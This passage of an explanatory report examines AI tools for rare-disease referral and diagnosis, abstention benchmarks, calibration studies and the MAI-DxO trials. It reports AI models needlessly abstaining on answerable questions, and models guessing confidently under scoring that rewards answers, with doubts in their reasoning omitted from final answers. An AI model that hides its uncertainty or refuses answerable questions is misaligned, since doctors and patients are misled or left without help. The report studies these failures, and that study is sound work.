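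CHEO's announcements don't give the share of affected children that ThinkRare misses. According to the University of Ottawa, 1% to 3% of children have rare genetic disorders, which would be 3,000 to 9,000 of the 300,000 records. Many of these children already have a diagnosis, but 21 new diagnoses is still a small number. Project manager Alexandre White-Brown told Spichak that data quality is worse for children who are not White and children from rural areas, so the rules may miss them more often.

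An early flag can still change a child's care. The boy ThinkRare flagged in September 2024 learned five months later that he had Char syndrome, a rare condition that can affect hearing, sight and sleep. His doctors then arranged a sleep assessment and yearly vision and hearing tests. Other Canadian hospitals plan to adopt ThinkRare, and one of them, McMaster Children's Hospital, was completing its own validation in February.

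### Referral systems tested on past records

Reported error rates for other referral systems come only from past records. *An algorithm to identify patients aged 0–3 with rare genetic disorders* describes PheIndex, which, like the rule-based ThinkRare, uses expert criteria, 13 in this case. PheIndex flagged 1,088 of 93,154 children, and a chart review found a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. These rates can't hold for all 93,154 children, because wrongly flagging 3% of the unaffected children would produce about 2,800 false alarms, more than twice the number it flagged. The reviewed charts must have contained a different mix of children.

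RareAlert, from Chen and colleagues, screens patients for rare disease at the first visit using only their basic details, history and physical examination. To build it, the researchers had ten language models score the risk of rare disease in 158,666 past cases, combined the scores and trained one small model to reproduce the result. Its AUROC of 0.917 was only slightly higher than the 0.909 from averaging the ten scores.

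The ten models' scores also ranked patients usefully but were poorly calibrated. Scores were usually higher for patients with rare diseases. But about half of the scores for patients without a rare disease were between 65 and 70 or between 75 and 80 out of 100, even though only a quarter of all the patients had one.

RareAlert's false-alarm rate also rose on cases from outside its original dataset. In the *RareLens* experiment with 23 physicians, a later version flagged about the same share of rare disease patients as before. The published range for overall accuracy, 76.4% to 82.9%, implies that it flagged 15% to 24% of patients without a rare disease. The table compares the earlier estimate for 1,000 patients, 50 of them with a rare disease, with one based on the outside cases.

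| Test cases | Rare patients flagged | Others flagged | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 77.8% | 6.5% | 39 | 62 |
| Outside cases | 78.4% | 15% to 24% | 39 | about 145 to 230 |

A clinic that planned for 62 needless referrals might therefore get two to four times as many. Neither test followed new patients, so the effect on waiting times and diagnoses is unknown.

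### Choosing the right specialty

A patient referred to the wrong specialist may wait for an appointment and then have to start again. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, tested 14 models on 629 past cases. The models had to choose one of 30 specialties based on what a doctor could learn at a first visit. Any specialty that two clinical reviewers had judged suitable counted as correct.

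The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose a suitable specialty 71.4% of the time. Over five runs per case, an average of 96.5% of its answers matched its most common answer for that case. Even if all the disagreement had occurred in cases it got wrong, about 88% of its answers in those cases would still have matched. A hospital that deferred only when repeated answers differed would therefore miss most of the model's errors.

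The 71.4% is also less impressive than it looks. In each of the five collections of cases, one specialty suited a large share of patients, such as neurology for 230 of 330 in the largest. Always choosing the most common suitable specialty in each collection would have been right 68.7% of the time. A hospital couldn't use that rule without already knowing the answers for each collection, but its score shows how strongly the mix of patients affects the results.

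On 78 cases from published reports, the models averaged 59.8%, compared with 49.1% for three nurses and 45.7% for three computer science graduates. The nurses had little experience with rare diseases, and their lead over the graduates could be due to chance. The results therefore don't show how the models would compare with a general practitioner or a geneticist.

### What the studies recorded about harm

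These results give little information about patients whose flags or leads were wrong, because the Boston researchers did not measure changes in care and CHEO's announcements mostly report diagnoses and their benefits. In Boston, families received only confirmed results, so the main burden of a false lead fell on the reviewers. A ThinkRare flag reaches the patient earlier, and about three in ten of the children with test results did not get a diagnosis. Some of these undiagnosed children may still have a genetic disease, since testing leaves about half of rare disease patients without a clear answer.

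Aranzazu Viñas, a researcher at the University of the Basque Country, told Spichak that AI errors may be harder to detect in rare diseases because the evidence is poorer. Her study suggests that doctors can keep trusting an AI's judgement after new clinical information shows it is wrong. Wrong diagnoses were a problem in rare disease long before AI. Stav Rones, a Manton Center patient who spoke at the OpenAI event, first received an incorrect diagnosis. He said people who don't know what they have may do things that harm them.

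### The case for speculative leads

Patients who have already seen every relevant specialist have little to gain from another referral unless it comes with a new idea. If the Boston model had returned their files without naming any candidates, most would have gone back to doctors who had already failed to diagnose them. Kyra, whose symptoms began when she was nine, received one of the 18 diagnoses shortly before she turned 28. A model that withheld every uncertain lead might have missed her disease.

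This is a good argument for showing experts uncertain leads, but we don't know how many of the 18 diagnoses a stricter model would have missed. A variant already listed as pathogenic in a public database is hardly speculative, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the confidence scores of the 18 successful leads. The most speculative example it describes is a possible link between the gene S1PR1 and vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment. Brownstein's first reaction was to reject it, but the model had found papers that supported it. The link remains unproven and is not one of the 18 diagnoses.

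How likely a lead must be to deserve attention depends on who receives it. If a hospital would spend up to 50 hours of expert time to get one diagnosis, and checking a lead takes two hours, a lead is worth checking when its chance of being right is above 2/50, or 4%. The threshold would be 50% if the system gave its answer directly to families and a wrong diagnosis did as much harm as a right one did good. An 80% threshold designed for final diagnoses would hide many leads that an expert should see.

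Boston's 18 diagnoses came from 750 to 2,250 candidates, a success rate of about 0.8% to 2.4%, so even a 4% threshold would exclude the average lead. At two hours per lead, reviewing them would be worthwhile only if reviewers could use the confidence score to focus on the better candidates. If they could dismiss most leads in a few minutes, the average lead might be worth checking too.

The argument is much weaker at a first visit. Most patients at that stage don't have a rare disease, the doctor can still refer them to someone with more relevant experience, and no team is waiting to test each suggestion. A wrong suggestion could also make the doctor too confident, as happened in the RaDaR trial.

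The Boston team hopes to rerun unsolved cases regularly, since new research can explain an old variant. The Manton Center has about 2,000 families without a diagnosis. At two to six candidates each, one rerun would produce 4,000 to 12,000 leads, far too many to check thoroughly every month. Beggs and his OpenAI co-author Suyash Shringarpure suggest alerting researchers only to relevant new findings. The system would then have to select which leads to withhold, and the team would need to check some of those to find out how many diagnoses the system was missing.

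## What general-purpose models should do with an unfamiliar case

The Boston researchers decided in advance who would see the model's leads and how to check them. Nobody has made such arrangements for someone who types their symptoms into ChatGPT. The same model may get a question from a geneticist, a junior doctor on a night shift or the parent of a sick child, and the text often doesn't show who is asking.

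A general-purpose language model also has no fixed list of diseases, so nobody can check beforehand whether the right answer is among its options. It has no known expert to defer to either. The rule for learning to defer compares the model's accuracy with that of the person who would take the case, but a chatbot's user might see a specialist, a general practitioner or nobody.

A general-purpose model has options that most classifiers lack. It can ask a question, suggest a test or, if it has a search tool, look for papers published after its training. A model trained in 2019 could find VEXAS this way. These options help only if the model uses them when it doesn't have a good answer, and much of the evidence on whether models do so comes from outside medicine.

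### Abstention outside medicine

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. Some rest on a false premise, call for an opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. A model passes if it expresses doubt, points out the problem or asks for the missing detail.

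Models' abstention rates on these questions ranged from nearly 100% on one set of general questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of clinical intake dialogues. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

Training a model to reason step by step made abstention worse. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they came from. It fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training usually helps most. Giving one of the models more room to reason raised its accuracy but left abstention the same or lower. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

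A likely cause is the reward used in training. Reasoning training typically rewards answers that a program can check, so it offers little practice at declining to answer. In Tülu, a family of open models with a published version from each stage of training, abstention fell after the stage that used this kind of reward.

Two pairs of open models are a narrow basis for a general claim, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. However, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) also found that more reasoning lowered abstention, in tests of GPT-5.4 on 6,069 robot tasks, including instructions that referred to an object that wasn't there. Model size again had little effect.

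The effect may be avoidable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, even when the models answer both. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes rewarding efficient reasoning as the remedy.

AbstentionBench is an incomplete guide to rare disease because it labels nearly every question as answerable or unanswerable without regard to which model is answering. A question about a patient with a known ultra-rare disease would count as answerable, so a model that abstained because it couldn't identify the disease would appear to have done so needlessly.

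### Models from 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, comes closer to that situation. Its questions have answers, and the model has to identify the ones it can't answer correctly. It loses points for wrong answers but not for declining. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists GPT-6 Astra first with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, its score implies that it answered about 24% wrongly and declined about 9%. One of the best models on this measure would then have guessed on nearly three quarters of the questions it did not answer correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of those questions on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, so a model can score well by declining almost everything. The lowest rate, 1%, belongs to a model with only about a billion parameters.

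*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49% and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average.

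Astra's abstention rate rose the most, by 11.1 points, from about 63% when the right answer was listed to about 74% when it was not. If half the questions had no right answer, only 74/(63 + 74) = 54% of Astra's abstentions would be on those questions. Some of the others may still have been sensible, because a model can be unsure of an answer that is on the list.

Chatbot users mostly depend on the hedges, or phrases that signal uncertainty, that a model includes unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that about three quarters of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. How firmly the models worded their answers separated right from wrong only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

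The models did worst at pointing out missing information. Of the 471 answers they gave to questions that didn't say what they were about, only 27 mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. A patient who asks "is this dose safe?" without naming the drug needs an answer that does one or the other.

### Why exam scoring encourages guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucination on the way developers score models. Like the medical exams, most benchmarks give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher than declining unless p is zero.

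Their remedy is to announce a confidence target, t, in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Declining still earns 0, and answering now earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than the confidence target t, so this scoring applies Chow's rule to an exam. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% target.)

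The effect on model rankings can be large. Suppose two models can both reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. On the other 400, the first declines to answer and the second guesses, getting 80 right and 320 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 680 |
| 1 (target 50%) | 600 | 360 |
| 3 (target 75%) | 600 | −280 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model that guesses ranks higher, although it makes 320 errors and the other makes none. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong. The tenth could give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for an answer containing errors. They argue that a few specialised tests of honesty can't outweigh the effect of this scoring, so developers should change how the main benchmarks are scored.

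The paper also explains why the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, leaves gaps that the model may fill by guessing. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, a model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appeared only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Many rare diseases pose a similar problem. A model can't work out from general principles which gene causes a newly described syndrome, and the link may appear in only one or two papers.

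One reply is that benchmarks aren't the only source of pressure to answer confidently. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, and people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Changing how benchmarks are scored would leave that incentive in place. The Arctic results also suggest that scoring can't be the whole explanation, since two models from the same company abstained on 0.2% and 63% of the same questions.

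Users may not need to wait for new benchmarks. *I-CALM* (2026) puts the rewards and penalties in the prompt of a model that has already been trained. A hospital could set a higher penalty for a missed cancer than for a missed wart. General warnings in the prompt hardly changed models' confidence on medical exam questions, but those warnings didn't specify a penalty.

Neither remedy works if a model is as overconfident as Qwen2.5-VL-32B was on ultra-rare diseases. A model that is 80% confident when its true chance of being right is 7% will answer under a 75% confidence target and lose points nearly every time. Training with such penalties might lower its confidence, but only if the training questions include enough diseases that it gets wrong.

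Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories for a model's answers, because a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. They also point out that even when a model has a search tool, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess if the search finds nothing useful.

### Does good deferral carry over between subjects?

Developers would find it much easier to make models safe on rare diseases if models that learned to defer on chemistry or history questions also deferred on medical cases. They could test this directly by training a model to defer only on non-medical questions and measuring how well it defers on medical cases, then repeating the experiment with training on medical cases and testing on non-medical questions. No known experiment has done this.

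*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to write "I don't know" and then tested on 8,220 AbstentionBench questions, 45% of them unanswerable, on subjects from school maths to clinical intake. To measure whether this training transfers to medicine, researchers would also have to keep medical questions out of the training and report the clinical results separately, since an average over 20 datasets could hide a failure on one.

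The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging. The AbstentionBench models that abstained almost perfectly on one set of general questions almost never abstained on the clinical questions in MediQ. Part of that gap may come from why the questions were unanswerable rather than from their subject. Nobody knows the answers to the general questions, while the clinical ones lacked details that a doctor could obtain by asking.

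Calibration doesn't carry over reliably even between two medical exams. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy after temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts all of a model's probabilities by one number.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Indian medical entrance exams | US medical licensing questions |
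|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.6 points | 5.6 points | 17.8 points |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 5.7 points | 5.6 points | 12.0 points |

Both models looked about as well calibrated on the Indian exams as on general knowledge, but the gap between their confidence and accuracy was two to three times as large on the US questions. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, but a hospital that tested a model on one exam would have misjudged how reliable its confidence was on the other. The ConfiDx models' ability to recognise insufficient evidence also carried over poorly to diseases left out of their training.

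A tendency to answer when it would be better to abstain may carry over more easily. In AbstentionBench, models given reasoning training mainly on problems with checkable answers also abstained less on other subjects. Training a model to solve harder maths problems could therefore make it less cautious about patients, even if the training used no medical data, so developers should repeat the medical tests after each such change.

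### When the AI does better than the available doctor

The main disagreement is about what a model should do when it detects an unfamiliar case. One side wants it to defer every time, because its diagnoses and confidence estimates are least reliable on such cases. The other side replies that most doctors are unfamiliar with these cases too, and that the model may still be the better diagnostician.

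A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 is the strongest evidence for the second view. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step simulations. A doctor or an AI system starts with little information, then chooses what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates a panel of experts simulated by one or more language models.

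EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians working alone were right in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to limit the cost of tests scored 81% on the difficult cases.

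Similarly, Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) summarises a study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

Under the rule that compares model and expert, Microsoft's averages favor keeping the case. For every 100 difficult cases, handing them all to a physician like those in the study would reduce the number of right diagnoses from 83 to 36. Selective deferral can also reduce the total, even if the system defers every case it would get wrong. Suppose it defers 30 cases, including all 17 that it would get wrong, and the physicians are right on 36% of the 30. The total is then 70 + 11 = 81 right diagnoses, two fewer than with no deferral.

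The result reverses if the deferred cases go to someone better. With a specialist team that is right on 70% of them, the total is 70 + 21 = 91. Microsoft's study didn't include such a team. This matters a lot because specialists or teams of doctors normally handle cases this hard, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. The 36% is for a generalist working alone, which is a fair comparison for a patient who can't reach anyone else.

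The cases were also hard but not necessarily unfamiliar to the model. All 304 had a published diagnosis and were available by June 2025, and none had a cause unknown to medicine. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 may have trained on some of the case reports or on discussions of them.

The reported accuracy also gives no credit for deferring, so it doesn't show whether MAI-DxO was less confident in the 17% of cases it got wrong. A hospital would need to know this before letting the system decide alone. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

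### Deferring to a test, a search or a specialist

Deferral can mean getting more evidence as well as handing the case to whichever doctor is nearby, though both sides tend to picture only the second. MAI-DxO gets more evidence throughout. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. Microsoft's 83% figure is therefore partly a result of postponing the diagnosis. It is an argument against giving the case to a less accurate person, but not against waiting for a test.

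It is hard to tell how much this approach contributes and how much the underlying models do. In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO's coordination raised the accuracy of various companies' models by an average of 11 percentage points. Сизов reports that much of the improvement in the published study came from stronger base models.

A model also needs to know when to stop asking for information, and simulations measure this skill imperfectly. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, analysed conversations based on 957 case reports, in which seven models could request examinations before answering. The rules allowed at most five responses, and the simulator sometimes replied that it had no relevant test information, so both affected when a model stopped. In a real clinic, a doctor could order a test that isn't in the case report.

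The right next step also depends on who is asking. If a doctor describes a patient with unexplained fever and low blood counts, the model can name the test that would best distinguish between the most likely diagnoses. A patient can't order that test, so the model should say what kind of doctor could, how soon to go and which findings to mention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a small model to follow a refusal with a clarification and scoring both parts.

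Search is the easiest option, and it works well for a disease that is in the literature but not in the model's training data. It can't identify a disease that nobody has described. For the market worker in Wuhan, it would have been useful for the model to state that his illness was unexplained and advise doctors to isolate him, send samples for sequencing and inform the health authority. This is true even if the model is better at diagnosis than every doctor in the hospital.

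The two sides therefore agree on many cases. If a decisive test is available, the model should recommend it, and if the only alternative is a less accurate doctor, the model should list candidate diagnoses and state how uncertain they are. The two sides still disagree about what to do when no test is left and no specialist is within reach. An uncertain diagnosis may do little harm to a patient with an untreatable condition but a great deal to one facing a dangerous drug, so a single confidence threshold can't suit both.

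### The cost of deferring too often

Developers' published rules account for the harm done by both wrong answers and missing ones. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. HealthBench, the company's set of 5,000 health conversations, scores models on skills that include responding under uncertainty, seeking missing context and referring emergencies to care.

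A ranking alone isn't enough to determine when a model should decline. Suppose a hedged diagnosis has a 30% chance of being right. If a right diagnosis gains the patient 5 points and a wrong one loses 1, offering it gains 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, which is better than declining. If a wrong one loses 5 points, the average is −2 and declining is better, yet both sets of values fit OpenAI's ranking.

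Needless abstention was a minor problem in AbstentionBench, where models were usually right to abstain when they did. In the Arctic test, some newer models abstained on 36% to 63% of questions that had a correct answer among the options, which suggests that needless abstention has become a real problem for them. These models had an explicit option to abstain, so the figures don't measure how often they would needlessly tell a patient to see a doctor.

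Advice to see a doctor is more useful to some people than others. A model should give it immediately to someone with crushing chest pain. For a rare disease patient who has already seen many doctors, it adds nothing unless it names a new kind of specialist or a new reason to go. Patients may also stop following the advice if every answer ends with it.

Needless referrals also delay other patients. Suppose a genetics clinic can see 100 new patients a month. One model refers 100 people, 20 of whom have a rare disease, and the clinic sees them all that month. A more cautious model refers 300 people, 25 of whom have a rare disease. If the clinic sees them in random order, it reaches only about 8 of the 25 in the first month, 12 fewer than with the first model, even though the cautious model found five more. A referral that gives its reason and urgency would help the clinic decide whom to see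 first.
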